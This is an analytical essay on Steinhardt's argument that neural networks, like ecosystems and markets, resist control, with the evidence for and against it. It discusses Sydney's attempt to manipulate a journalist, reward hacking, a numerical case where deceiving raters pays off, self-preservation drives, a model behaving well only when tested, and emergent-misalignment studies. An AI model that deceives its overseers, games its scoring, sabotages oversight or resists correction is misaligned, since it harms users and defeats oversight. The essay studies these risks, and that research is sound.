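# Jacob Steinhardt's "Complex Systems are Hard to Control": the argument, its reception and its lessons for AI

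## What does the essay argue, and how was it received?

"Complex Systems are Hard to Control" is a short essay on the safety of neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published it on his blog, Bounded Regret, in April 2023. He argues that neural networks, like ecosystems, financial markets and pathogens, are complex adaptive systems, meaning that they have many interacting parts that adapt to their surroundings and to one another over time. Attempts to control such systems often go wrong, and he expects the same with neural networks unless developers supplement ordinary engineering with new methods.

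OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4, a stronger model, three weeks before the essay came out. In between, Microsoft added a chatbot, known as Sydney, to its Bing search engine. It insisted to one user that the year was 2022 and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Because companies were building these products, it was natural to treat their safety as another engineering problem. Steinhardt considers this approach useful but argues that it leaves out something important.

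Steinhardt's argument assumes some knowledge of how neural networks are trained. A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. The connections between units carry numbers, called weights, which set how strongly one unit affects the next. Developers set the weights through a training procedure that adjusts them repeatedly, each time in a direction that slightly improves the network's output on the training examples. For a language model, the first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. A smaller stage, fine-tuning, then shapes how the pretrained model behaves. Steinhardt had explained the difference two months earlier, in *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*. Pretraining rewards the right next fragment of text, whereas fine-tuning on human ratings rewards a whole reply that people judge helpful or accurate. In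 both stages, developers choose the examples and the scoring, which shape the model's behaviour only indirectly.

### The argument in steps

Steinhardt does not number his steps, but the essay has a clear order.

1. Complex adaptive systems have two hallmarks. One is emergence: the whole behaves in ways that nobody can easily predict from the parts. The other is the feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its source. A positive loop amplifies a change and a negative loop dampens it.
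2. These hallmarks produce four properties that frustrate control. The system adjusts to whatever someone does to it (adaptivity). Small pushes can have large or strange effects (nonlinearity). Order appears with nobody in charge, which leaves no obvious place to intervene (self-organization). Several parts can do the same job, so that changing one of them changes little (redundancy).
3. The usual tools of engineering are reliability, modularity and redundancy. In a complex adaptive system they either miss these difficulties or prove impossible to apply.
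4. Such systems also acquire emergent goals, outcomes that the system as a whole pushes towards although no designer or component set them as the aim. Self-preservation and growth are common ones.
5. Neural networks are complex adaptive systems.
6. Work on their safety therefore needs methods beyond those of traditional engineering.

Steinhardt calls a system "hard to control" if it resists outside correction or responds to it unpredictably. Traffic is one of his examples, because when a city builds highways to relieve congestion, the highways attract new drivers who fill them. This does not imply that control is hopeless, and the fact that he goes on to recommend safety measures suggests he does not think it is.

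The essay argues only briefly that engineering methods fall short in complex systems. A government that wants to change a culture can seek reliability by testing its messages on many audiences and spreading them through many channels, but a counterculture may still rise against them. Steinhardt agrees that modularity, which means building a system from separate parts that engineers can test and repair one at a time, could help. But he thinks it is almost unattainable when the parts keep adjusting to each other. His example is the United States government, whose branches have adapted to one another over time and found ways to reach beyond their original powers. Redundancy can either help or hinder control. An engineer fits a second pump so that losing the first does no harm, but in a complex system redundancy also protects behaviour that somebody wants to remove. For example, traffic redirected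 from one street moves to the streets nearby.

All three illustrations come from society, so they bear on neural networks only if the comparison with societies and ecosystems is sound. The argument therefore depends most on its fifth step, which a later section examines.

### Goals that nobody chose

Emergent goals are the most distinctive part of the essay and the part a newcomer is most likely to misread. A system can have them without having a mind. Steinhardt's first example is an ant colony, which finds food, builds a nest and defends itself, even though each ant follows simple rules and has no plan for the colony.

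His example from human society is the COVID-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists write R for the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Steinhardt suggests that for parts of the pandemic, society seemed to have a "goal" of keeping R close to 1, although nobody wanted this. When case counts fell, people became less cautious and R rose again; when counts rose, people took more care and R fell. This negative feedback loop would explain why many policies had surprisingly little effect, since people became less careful whenever a policy lowered infections.

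Steinhardt draws two conclusions from such cases. First, a system's emergent goals can differ from its official purpose. In some companies, for example, managers launch products to win promotion and then abandon them, whatever the company's stated principles. Second, a system's goals can differ from those of the people in it, since well-meaning groups can do harm and self-interested groups can make useful products.

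Steinhardt names self-preservation and growth as goals that recur across very different systems. He explains their presence in living things by natural selection, but for bureaucracies and companies he mostly relies on common observation. For neural networks, he uses an argument from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to resist change and gather power. This argument applies only if a network has first learned to optimize for something, and Steinhardt presents it with that condition.

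Steinhardt also considers the objection that ants, voters and firms are agents of a sort, while artificial neurons are not. He replies that agent-like parts might form at a level between the neuron and the whole network, and that a deployed model operates among people and companies, which are agents. He admits that resistance to change and emergent goals, the worst of the difficulties, were "not yet commonplace" in neural networks when he wrote, but he expected them to appear later and wanted work on them to begin at once.

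The essay makes six practical recommendations: make the boundary between good and bad behaviour sharp rather than gradual, leave some systems unbuilt, keep AI systems diverse, avoid positive feedback loops, grow large safe systems from small safe ones, and train models to have limited aims.

### Where the ideas came from

Steinhardt presents little of this as new. He says the essay sets out the general intuition behind warnings he had already given about particular cases. It builds on his earlier posts, which in turn drew on ideas from physics.

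In 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson published "More Is Different", an essay on how changes in quantity can produce changes in kind. Steinhardt (2022) applied the idea to machine learning in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*. One of his examples is grokking. On certain artificial logic and mathematics problems, a network trained for 1,000 steps gets every training example right but almost every new example wrong. After about 100,000 steps its score on new examples suddenly climbs, and by a million it is nearly perfect. Someone extending the early trend would have predicted no improvement.

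Steinhardt uses "emergence" slightly differently in the two essays. In 2022 he meant a qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and in 2023 he meant behaviour at one scale that people cannot easily reduce to behaviour at smaller scales. Either can occur without the other. An ant colony is hard to understand from a single ant even if the colony isn't growing, and a network might abruptly gain a skill that somebody later explains part by part. Much of Steinhardt's evidence that neural networks exhibit emergence fits the 2022 meaning, since it consists of new behaviours that appear as developers make networks bigger. Such behaviours are good evidence that networks are hard to forecast, but weaker evidence that they are hard to explain in terms of their parts.

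What Steinhardt criticizes has also changed. In 2022 he used "engineering" to mean predicting AI by extending past trends, and he said explicitly that he was not criticizing engineering as a way to build impressive systems. By 2023 he was questioning whether the methods used to build those systems are enough to make them safe.

The February 2023 post has the most worked-out of the earlier warnings. Suppose human raters score a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer earns 6, a deceptive answer that escapes notice earns 6.5, and a deceptive answer that the raters catch earns 1. If p is the chance of escaping notice, deception pays only when

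6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6,

which gives p > 10/11, or about 91%. A model that could fool the raters 90% of the time would have no reason to try, and one that could do so 92% of the time would have reason to try always. In practice the odds vary from question to question, so *Emergent deception and emergent optimization* allows for a smoother rise. The numbers are invented, but they show concretely what nonlinearity might mean in training, which the general essay never quite does: a small gain in ability could produce a large change in conduct, and tests of the weaker model would have given no warning.

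One of the essay's more unusual sources is a book of laws about why systems fail, which the American paediatrician John Gall first published in 1975. The trade edition, *Systemantics* (Gall, 1977), is mainly about large human organizations and is written in mock-scientific language. Its library record lists it under anecdotes and satire. Steinhardt cites the book three times, and takes from it the claims that systems grow and encroach on other domains, and that they develop goals of their own as soon as they exist. Gall accompanies the first claim with a mock law that systems grow by 5 to 6 percent a year. For the second, he distinguishes a system's stated purpose, what it really does, and the goals of the system itself, the first of which is to survive. Expecting philosophers to object, he says more carefully that the system "behaves as if it has a will to live". Steinhardt's claim about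 emergent goals likewise requires only that systems behave as if they have goals.

Gall supports these claims only with anecdotes, such as the day the United Nations set aside the world's problems to debate whether its employees should fly first class. The stories are funny and many readers will recognize their own employers in them, but he picked them because they fit his claims. Steinhardt's third borrowing from Gall changes the original. Gall holds that a complex system that works has invariably evolved from a simple system that worked, while Steinhardt writes that a large *safe* system *often* evolves from a small safe one. "Often" is easier to defend than "invariably", but Gall's examples don't support Steinhardt's change from working to safe, because a system can work well and still be dangerous.

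Gall's ideas probably reached the essay through Dan Hendrycks, a former doctoral student in Steinhardt's group, whom Steinhardt credits as an early proponent of the complex-systems view. Hendrycks cited a later edition of Gall's book in his 2022 paper *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. That year he and Thomas Woodside also argued in a series of posts that deep learning shows many hallmarks of complex systems, and they presented simplified lessons taken mostly from Gall. They applied these ideas mainly to the research community, including its safety culture, its funding and the variety of approaches it pursues, while Steinhardt applied them to the models.

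### What GPT-4 wrote

According to the essay's closing statement, Steinhardt conceived the idea and structure. GPT-4 produced the examples of complex systems and the reasons they are hard to control, and Steinhardt worked with it on the lessons for AI safety. He wrote the remaining sections, and edited and sometimes expanded GPT-4's text.

This explains why most of the essay's examples are generic sketches, without places, dates or measured results. An unnamed city builds highways. An unnamed park brings in a predator to deal with an invasive species, and the predator eats native animals too. Central banks cut interest rates, and a bubble follows. These sketches make the idea easy to grasp, but they can't show how often control fails. The next section compares some of them with documented cases.

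### Reception and restatement

The essay drew modest attention. Steinhardt reposted it on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate on AI risk takes place and where readers vote on posts. It has 42 points and 5 comments there, compared with 185 points and 43 comments for "What will GPT-2030 look like?", a forecast he posted two months later. His advice on running group meetings, posted in the two weeks before the essay, has 60 points.

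One commenter rejected the essay's core argument, calling its thesis partly circular and objecting that its examples show single attempts at control, whereas people learn from repeated ones. Another became more pessimistic about alignment after reading it. A third saw modern civilization as the grandest uncontrolled system, and a fourth hoped that research into the inner workings of neural networks might make them modular after all. The comments also included an experimental summary by GPT-4.

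Votes are a poor measure of how much a post is used, however. The February post on deception has 64 points and no comments, yet it became a reading in the AI Safety Fundamentals governance course, for which TYPE III AUDIO recorded a narration. Other people have continued to apply complexity theory to AI. In the textbook chapter *Complex systems*, Hendrycks (2024) warns of the unintended side effects of interventions and lists Gall among the readings. But Hendrycks held this view before Steinhardt wrote the essay, so the chapter continues Hendrycks's own line of work. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a similar argument about policy, but the shared theme is not evidence that it drew on Steinhardt's essay.

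Steinhardt returned to the subject in an October 2023 post on misalignment and misuse, with "unwanted drive" as the new central term. A drive is a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes a system or its surroundings towards some outcome, and it is unwanted if nobody built it in and its consequences are bad. A chatbot that keeps insisting on a false claim and tries to convince a doubtful user has a drive, whereas merely stating the claim is an error. Steinhardt preferred "drive" to "goal" because behaviour can do damage without aiming at anything, like a bull in a china shop.

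Steinhardt also shortened his long list of comparisons, and now wrote that the best analogy for misalignment might be biology and pathogens. He argued that training adapts an AI system to data much as an environment adapts an organism, so most of the system's properties arise without anyone designing them. Like a virus, the system could also copy itself and become hard to contain.

The October version is stronger in one respect, because it identifies two places the trouble would come from. One is reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score at the expense of what its designers meant. In one experiment, a network tasked with improving traffic speed on a highway blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but made traffic worse overall. The other is a skill that stays in use when its original purpose no longer applies. For example, cats evolved to hunt for food, but well-fed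 cats still kill birds.

It also includes a limiting mechanism that the April essay lacked. Steinhardt expects most drives to limit themselves under varied training, since a drive that took over a model's behaviour would lower the model's reward elsewhere. He lists three exceptions: drives useful enough that training never limits them, drives whose limits fine-tuning removes, and drives that activate too rarely for training to correct them. He thinks developers could probably deal with such problems if they worked hard enough, so he sees more of the danger in developers who would not make the effort.

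## Do its examples show that complex systems resist control?

Steinhardt writes that straightforward attempts to control complex adaptive systems have unintended consequences, and he calls this the common thread in his examples, including traffic, ecosystems and markets. Most of the support for this claim comes from generic examples that GPT-4 wrote, but several of them closely resemble real cases. For these, we can ask what happened when somebody built a road or released a predator, how strongly the system responded, and whether a later attempt went better.

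### Roads and tolls

In Steinhardt's traffic example, new highways attract so many drivers that congestion gets worse. Economists call the extra driving induced demand. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured it across 228 American metropolitan areas with data from 1983, 1993 and 2003. A simple correlation between roads and traffic would prove little, because governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow, or to prop up places in decline. Duranton and Turner instead predicted each area's highways from old maps whose makers could hardly have foreseen modern traffic: the 1947 interstate plan, the railways of 1898, and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850.

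Duranton and Turner's preferred estimate is that 10% more interstate highway causes 10.3% more driving on interstates. Trucks account for about 29% of the increase. Residents also drive more, and people move to areas with better roads. Surprisingly little of the new traffic is diverted from other roads.

So the sketch is right that building highways is a poor way to relieve congestion, but wrong, at least as a general rule, that it makes congestion worse. If road space grows by 10% and driving by 10.3%, the traffic on each lane barely changes, and the network carries more travel. Duranton and Turner mention cases in which an extra road reduces a network's capacity, but they set these aside as pathological. The belief that new highways make congestion worse may come partly from background growth in traffic. Between 1983 and 2003, daily traffic on an average lane of interstate rose from 4,832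 vehicles to 9,361, while the length of the lanes grew by only about 6% a decade. A city that opened a highway early in that period would probably have seen worse congestion by the end of it, whatever effect the highway had.

In January 2025 New York began charging drivers of passenger cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) uses Google Maps data to compare speeds there with those in a weighted mix of other large American cities, which stands in for New York without the toll. It estimates that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, which fits the idea that some drivers returned once they learned that the roads were faster. Steinhardt describes this kind of adaptation, but here it reversed only about a third of the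 early gain. New drivers can use up all the time saved by adding a road, but drivers must still pay the $9 toll however many of them return.

The toll also tests Steinhardt's example of redundancy, in which traffic redirected from one street just moves to the streets nearby. Opponents of the toll had predicted a similar shift, and most economists in a survey before the launch were unsure whether traffic would increase just outside the zone. Cook and colleagues found that traffic got faster there too. Speeds rose by 6.4% on roads where at least 80% of drivers also cross the zone, and even trips that never touched the zone sped up by 0.4% to 1.9%. They detected no change in foot traffic or in spending at shops and restaurants.

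Other measures are less clear. The MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the agency that runs the toll, reports 27 million fewer vehicles in the first year, a drop of 11%, but weekday speeds in the zone only 4% higher than in 2024. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% below the same period of 2025, so there is no sign of a rebound in the number of vehicles. Yet the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds has dropped to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its open records. These figures measure different things. The 4% is a change from one year to the next, and the taxi measure covers only one kind of vehicle. Only the 11% is an attempt to isolate the toll's effect, by comparing New York with an estimate of New York without a toll, and it depends on how well the other cities stand in for New York.

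The mix of vehicles has also shifted. SparkyData found that entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7% between the two years, while entries by taxis and for-hire cars, which can pay a smaller charge per trip, rose by 2%.

The LessWrong commenter complained about single attempts at control, reasoning that a system with feedback loops also sends signals to the people trying to control it, who can do better next time. The objection is sound for traffic, because Steinhardt's traffic example stops at the failed highway. The economist William Vickrey had proposed the better remedy, charging for Manhattan's roads, in the 1950s, but Congress blocked one plan in 1977 and another failed in the state Assembly in 2008. Steinhardt could reply that politics is a complex system too. That may be so, but then the hard part was getting people to agree on the charge, and the traffic responded much as the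 theory predicted.

### The cane toad

The cane toad fits the essay much better. Sugar growers imported the toads to Puerto Rico to eat insect pests, and 150 went from there to Hawaii in 1932. According to *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations*, collectors shipped 101 of their descendants to Australia in 1935, where people working with the growers on pest control released thousands of offspring along the Queensland coast. *Anthropogenically modified habitats favor bigger and bolder lizards* calls the attempt to control the insects unsuccessful.

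The toads, however, now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres, as *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* reports. In the essay's sketch the imported predator eats native animals, but in Australia the worst damage occurred when large native predators ate the toads and died of their poison. Populations of the yellow-spotted monitor, a big lizard, fell by more than 90% where the toads arrived. The related lace monitor also declined at the front of the invasion, but it remains common in many places that toads colonised long ago.

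Earlier experience gave little warning of this. Toads in Hawaii are fairly sedentary, while those at Australia's western invasion front spread much faster. The commenter's point about repeated attempts doesn't help much here either. New York can change its toll, but nobody can remove a breeding population of toads that covers much of a continent. People learn from a failed attempt only if they can still make another, and the essay would have been stronger if it had separated reversible mistakes from irreversible ones.

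Still, one notorious failure doesn't show how often such releases fail, and some have gone very well. In the late 1880s, an insect called the cottony cushion scale was destroying California's citrus groves. The vedalia beetle, a ladybird imported from Australia, brought it under control within a few years. The beetle feeds almost entirely on scale insects of this kind, whereas cane toads eat all sorts of invertebrates. People can check an animal's diet before they release it, and the toad's would have counted against it. Two cases can't show how reliable that check is, but they suggest that the danger of introducing a species depends on more than the complexity of the ecosystem.

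### Drug resistance and the fall in deaths from infection

Pathogens adapt through natural selection. A drug kills the susceptible bacteria, the few that can survive it multiply, and after enough generations the drug works less well. Steinhardt's appendix gives similar examples of people adapting to controls. When governments limit campaign donations, the money moves to super PACs, committees that spend it independently of the candidates. When they block websites, users find ways around the block. Repeated attempts at control are less reassuring in these cases than with traffic, because the pathogens or people being controlled also adapt.

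But drug resistance doesn't mean that people have failed to control a disease. Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of progress, makes this point in *How to tame a complex system*, published by The Roots of Progress, a general argument that doesn't mention Steinhardt. Crawford grants that infectious disease is complex, evolves and can't be fully predicted. Yet he says people have cut deaths from it "by orders of magnitude", a trend he dates back about 150 years. He gives no series of death rates, and the phrase is imprecise because the fall has varied greatly between diseases. Still, deaths have clearly fallen, and nobody now dies of smallpox.

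His explanation is that the complex system has some simple features. Almost all pathogens reach people by a handful of routes, such as food, water, air, insect bites and wounds. Almost all die in sufficient heat or in harsh chemicals like bleach, and almost none can pass through latex. Clean water, sterile instruments and gloves therefore work against thousands of species, including unidentified ones. A bacterium that evolves resistance to one antibiotic is still far from surviving an autoclave. The resistance example is true, but it describes a setback in what has been, overall, one of the most successful efforts at control in history.

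Crawford's other theme is that people can insulate themselves from what they cannot control, such as the weather. They irrigate crops, heat buildings and evacuate cities before a hurricane arrives. Engineers who cannot predict the next flood can still find out how high a hundred-year flood is and build the levee higher than that. Crawford concludes that people can control a system without predicting it perfectly, so long as they know how far it varies.

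This is a good answer to anyone who thinks complexity makes people helpless, but it answers Steinhardt only in part, because he is concerned with systems that have to respond to correction. A levee protects a town without making the river any easier to control. That is enough if people only need to stay dry, but not if they need the system to do a job. A city can't insulate itself from its own traffic, because the traffic is how people get to work. Knowing the range of variation also helps only while the range stays the same, and it can change when people adapt to attempts to control them, as tax avoiders do by studying the tax code.

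Protecting against one risk can create others. In *Learning How to Control Complex Systems*, the physicist Seth Lloyd compares a nineteenth-century farmer, who planted some corn in case the wheat failed, with a modern one, who sells options to guarantee an income. The options tie the farm to financial markets, where heavily leveraged traders "fail spectacularly" when their bets go bad. Lloyd thinks scientists and engineers have been hugely successful at control, but that success always opens up new ways to fail. His view seems fairer to the record than either Steinhardt's list of failures or Crawford's list of successes.

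The interest-rate example is the hardest to assess, because economists dispute how much low rates contribute to asset bubbles and Steinhardt doesn't name a particular bubble. Central banks also revisit their rates several times a year, so the example describes one of a long series of decisions.

### Circularity and the separation of powers

The LessWrong commenter also calls the thesis partly circular, on the grounds that people define complexity partly by how hard a system is to understand, and a system that is hard to understand is naturally hard to control. Steinhardt's definition of a complex adaptive system mostly avoids this problem because it is based on interaction and adaptation, not difficulty. New York's traffic meets that definition and still responded to the toll more or less as intended, so the thesis can have counterexamples, which a circular thesis could not.

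The objection is right about one part of the argument. Steinhardt infers from emergence that nobody can trace failures to individual components, which adds little to his definition of emergence. The selection of examples is a more serious weakness, which the commenter doesn't raise. Every intervention in the essay's list of control difficulties backfires, meets resistance or runs into complications, so the list doesn't show how often attempts at control fail.

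The commenter's objection is stronger for the United States government. Steinhardt cites the War Powers Resolution and the commerce clause as evidence that its branches have outgrown their original limits. As the commenter points out, this doesn't show whether more would have gone wrong without separated powers, because Steinhardt makes no comparison with a government that lacks them. One of his examples even counts against him. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 to restrain presidents who were sending troops to fight without its approval, which looks like one module trying to check another. The examples still support a narrower claim, that modules in an adaptive system don't stay neatly separate and somebody has to keep maintaining the boundaries, though imperfect boundaries may still be much better than none.

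### Unpredictable is not the same as uncontrollable

Much of the essay's case infers that complex systems are hard to control because they are hard to predict. Mathematics has clear examples of systems that are hard to predict but can be controlled. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its state grow until long-range prediction becomes practically impossible. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott and Celso Grebogi and the mathematician James Yorke showed how to hold such a system steady with small, well-timed adjustments.

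A standard toy model shows the idea. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, such as the size of an insect population as a share of its maximum, and let each generation follow from the last by the rule

x′ = r x (1 − x).

When the growth parameter r is 3.9, the population fluctuates chaotically. It would stay constant at x = 0.7436, but this equilibrium is unstable. Each step multiplies a small deviation by about −1.9, so the population lands on the other side of the equilibrium, almost twice as far away. If x starts at 0.7536, which is 0.010 too high, the deviation is about −0.019 after one step and about 0.117 after four.

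Suppose a controller can adjust r slightly at each step. Near the balance point, raising r by some amount raises the next x by about 0.19 times that amount. To cancel an expected deviation of −0.019, the controller raises r by about 0.10, from 3.9 to 4.0, for that one step, which leaves a deviation of about −0.001. A second correction, lowering r by about 0.008, leaves a deviation of roughly a hundred-thousandth. Each time, the controller changes r by ten times the current deviation. If x is too far away for a small change to work, the controller can wait, because the chaotic motion will sooner or later bring x close.

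The controller must measure the system's current state, predict one step ahead, and act before the error grows, but it never needs a long-range forecast. The sensitivity that ruins long-range prediction even helps, because it lets small nudges have large effects.

These requirements can be severe in practice. Controlling the brain this way would take extremely precise models and far finer means of intervention than researchers usually have, according to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine. One scientist who contributed to the essay prefers to change the parameters that govern a system instead of steering its state. This also works in the toy model. If r stays at 2.9, each step multiplies a small deviation by −0.9, so errors die away without steering. New York's toll is closer to this second method, because it changes the price of driving into Manhattan but drivers still decide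 for themselves whether to come.

However, the toy model leaves out what matters most to Steinhardt, because its controller knows the equation, or at least the two numbers that describe the system near its balance point, and the insects never adapt to the controller. The controller could estimate those numbers from past behaviour, but only if the system kept behaving as before. If the insects came to absorb half of every nudge, raising r by 0.10 would have the effect of raising it by 0.05, and the deviation of 0.010 would become about −0.010, no smaller in size than before. The controller could respond by doubling its nudges, provided it noticed the change in time and the insects did not adapt again.

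## Are neural networks complex adaptive systems in the sense that matters?

Steinhardt's comparison of neural networks with ecosystems and markets depends on whether the networks adapt, and to what. The answer differs for three systems that people loosely call "the AI". The first is a network in training, whose weights change at every step. The second is the trained model that answers users' questions, whose weights developers usually fix once training ends. The third is the larger system that includes the deployed model, its users, the company that runs it and the software around it.

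Steinhardt moves between the three. When he defines a complex adaptive system, he names a network's weights and layers as the parts that adapt, which they do during training. But his main example of an emergent goal is Sydney, a model already in public use.

### A network in training

The philosopher James Ladyman and the physicist Karoline Wiesner proposed a general test for complexity. A complex system must have many interacting elements, no central control, feedback from earlier interactions to later ones, and openness to its surroundings. It must also show at least one typical product of complexity, such as robustness to the loss of some parts. In 2023 a scholar in the SERI MATS research programme applied this test to neural networks in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety.

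Size is the easiest condition for neural networks to meet. Large models at the time had hundreds of thousands of artificial neurons and up to about a trillion parameters, compared with around 100,000 bees in a beehive.

The other conditions depend on how training works. In the forward pass, each neuron adds up the signals it receives, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, then adds a constant and puts the total through a fixed function. The result, called its activation, goes on to the next neurons. At the output, the training procedure measures the error in the network's answer, and an error signal travels back through the same connections. Each neuron adds up the error signals that reach it, again multiplied by the weights, and scales the total by how sensitive its own activation was to its input. Take the weight w between two neurons. If a is the activation of the sending neuron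 and δ is the scaled error signal at the receiving one, then

∂(error)/∂w = δ × a.

The procedure moves w a small step in whichever direction reduces the error. Suppose a is 0.5 and δ is 0.2. Raising w slightly would raise the error by 0.1 times the increase in w, so the procedure lowers w. If a is 0, w doesn't change, however large the error is.

This satisfies the feedback condition, because each change in a weight depends on signals that earlier weights helped to produce. The network is open because examples and error signals keep arriving from outside. The post treats control as decentralised because each update uses only the two signals at the ends of a connection, with no information about how the other weights will change. It compares this to a hive on a hot day, where each bee reacts to the heat independently and together they cool the hive.

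Decentralisation is the least convincing of the four. Every δ derives from one error score, which the developers choose, and ecosystems and markets have nothing like it. Steinhardt acknowledges that this score in some sense controls the whole process.

Still, a network in training meets the definition. That doesn't show that it resists control, just as it didn't for New York's traffic, because none of the conditions concerns what happens when somebody tries to change the system. Adaptation during training even helps the developers, because the weights change in ways that lower the error the developers have specified, unlike bacteria, which adapt in ways that defeat a drug. Adaptation causes problems when that error is a poor measure of what the developers want, as with the network that blocked the highway on-ramps.

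The update rule also suggests that correction could fail if the neurons behind some bad behaviour are inactive on every training example. Their activation a is then zero, so training doesn't change the weights leading out of them. This is one way a network could end up with the rarely active drives that Steinhardt later worried about. Steinhardt also cites evidence that networks often learn several copies of the same function. Training can adjust all the active copies at once, but it would miss any that stay inactive throughout training.

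### A trained network with fixed weights

Once the weights are fixed, a network no longer adapts in Steinhardt's sense. It can respond to earlier parts of a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, contrasts this with a person, whose brain is permanently different after ten minutes of thinking about a hard science question.

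Byrnes was replying to a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope whose title, "AI is easy to control", nearly contradicts Steinhardt's. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In the passages Byrnes quotes, they argue mainly that developers have more access to a network than parents have to a child's brain. Parents can influence the brain only from outside, whereas developers can read every weight in a network and calculate which changes would produce the behaviour they want. Developers also choose all of the network's inputs, and they can reset it after each experiment, so it cannot adapt to them.

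Being able to reset the system would solve much of what went wrong with the highways and the toads. A developer can try a thousand changes on identical copies of a model and keep the best one, but a city can't try ten different tolls on the same morning, and nobody can restore Queensland to how it was in 1934, before the toads arrived.

However, having access to a network's internals doesn't mean understanding them. Byrnes imagines a model that reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, and says it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana". If an aeroplane tended to pitch left in thin air, its designers could probably explain that fairly quickly. Developers can change a network's behaviour without being able to explain it, because the update rule doesn't depend on an explanation, but then they have to rely on tests to find out what else they have changed.

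Byrnes also thinks that future AI may keep learning as it works, like a brain. Each experiment would then change the AI, as would ordinary activity such as reading the news. Belrose answered in the comments under his post that developers could include this learning in their experiments, roll the system back, cut its reasoning short or force it to explain itself in ordinary language. That seems right as long as developers notice the problem in time. A model that could tell a test from real use might behave well in every test, so repeating the tests would not reveal the problem.

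A LessWrong commenter saw Steinhardt's essay itself as evidence that models like GPT-4 can be controlled, because GPT-4 had written parts of it on request. This is fair evidence that such models usually do what people ask, which is a large part of control. But the task was easy to check and nobody was trying to get the model to do something else, so it is weak evidence about harder cases. The result also wasn't entirely what Steinhardt would have wanted, since GPT-4's mistake about highways remained after he edited the text.

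### Could part of a network act like an agent?

Steinhardt suggests that agent-like parts might form inside a network, and he supports this by comparing them to obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have compulsions, such as constant cleaning, that do them no good, yet they rationalize giving in and sometimes resist treatment. He concludes that OCD is a subnetwork of the brain that shows agency through the compulsion and self-preservation through the rationalizations.

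This argument is too hasty. Psychologists commonly explain compulsions by a feedback loop, in which washing relieves anxiety for a while and the relief strengthens the habit. Such a loop can persist without any part of the brain trying to protect it. Many patients also know that their compulsions are unreasonable and want to be rid of them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a subagent has taken over their reasoning.

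The comparison is weaker still for a network with fixed weights, since repeating a habit can't strengthen it. In *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker points out that brains, even those of larval zebrafish, send signals constantly, while the networks behind today's language models do not. The speaker suspects, but only as an opinion, that this makes the models less able to act on their own. Software such as AI agents supplies some of the missing activity by repeatedly feeding a model's output back to it. During training, a loop like the one in OCD could arise if a habit kept earning a better score.

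### Emergent misalignment

Better evidence of structure between the neuron and the whole network appeared in 2025. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, blatantly wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 test questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When they asked a model trained on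 bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on wrong answers produced misalignment in every subject, while training on correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong ones.

To find out what had changed inside the models, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into many simpler patterns called features. They picked 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen after the fine-tuning, and tested the effect of turning each one up. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. Turning up the most effective, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution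 of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features with both effects in openly available models too. Turning up a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

The result partly supports Steinhardt's argument. A narrow change in training had broad effects that surprised the people who made it, which is what he means by nonlinearity. But the models did not resist correction. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A subagent trying to preserve itself should have been harder to remove. They measured misalignment only through answers to test questions, though, so the tendency might survive in situations the questions don't cover.

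It is also unclear how much the malicious content matters. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless preferences. Among coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. Earlier research had reported 4.01% for deliberately flawed code. If training on harmless preferences can produce as much misalignment as training on flawed code, rates this low are poor evidence that a model has adopted a villainous character. The results do support Steinhardt's broader point, because the side effects of fine-tuning are even harder to foresee when harmless data can cause them.

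More natural training data seems to have weaker effects. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs made from the same material did. Wang and colleagues trained models to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks. The models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

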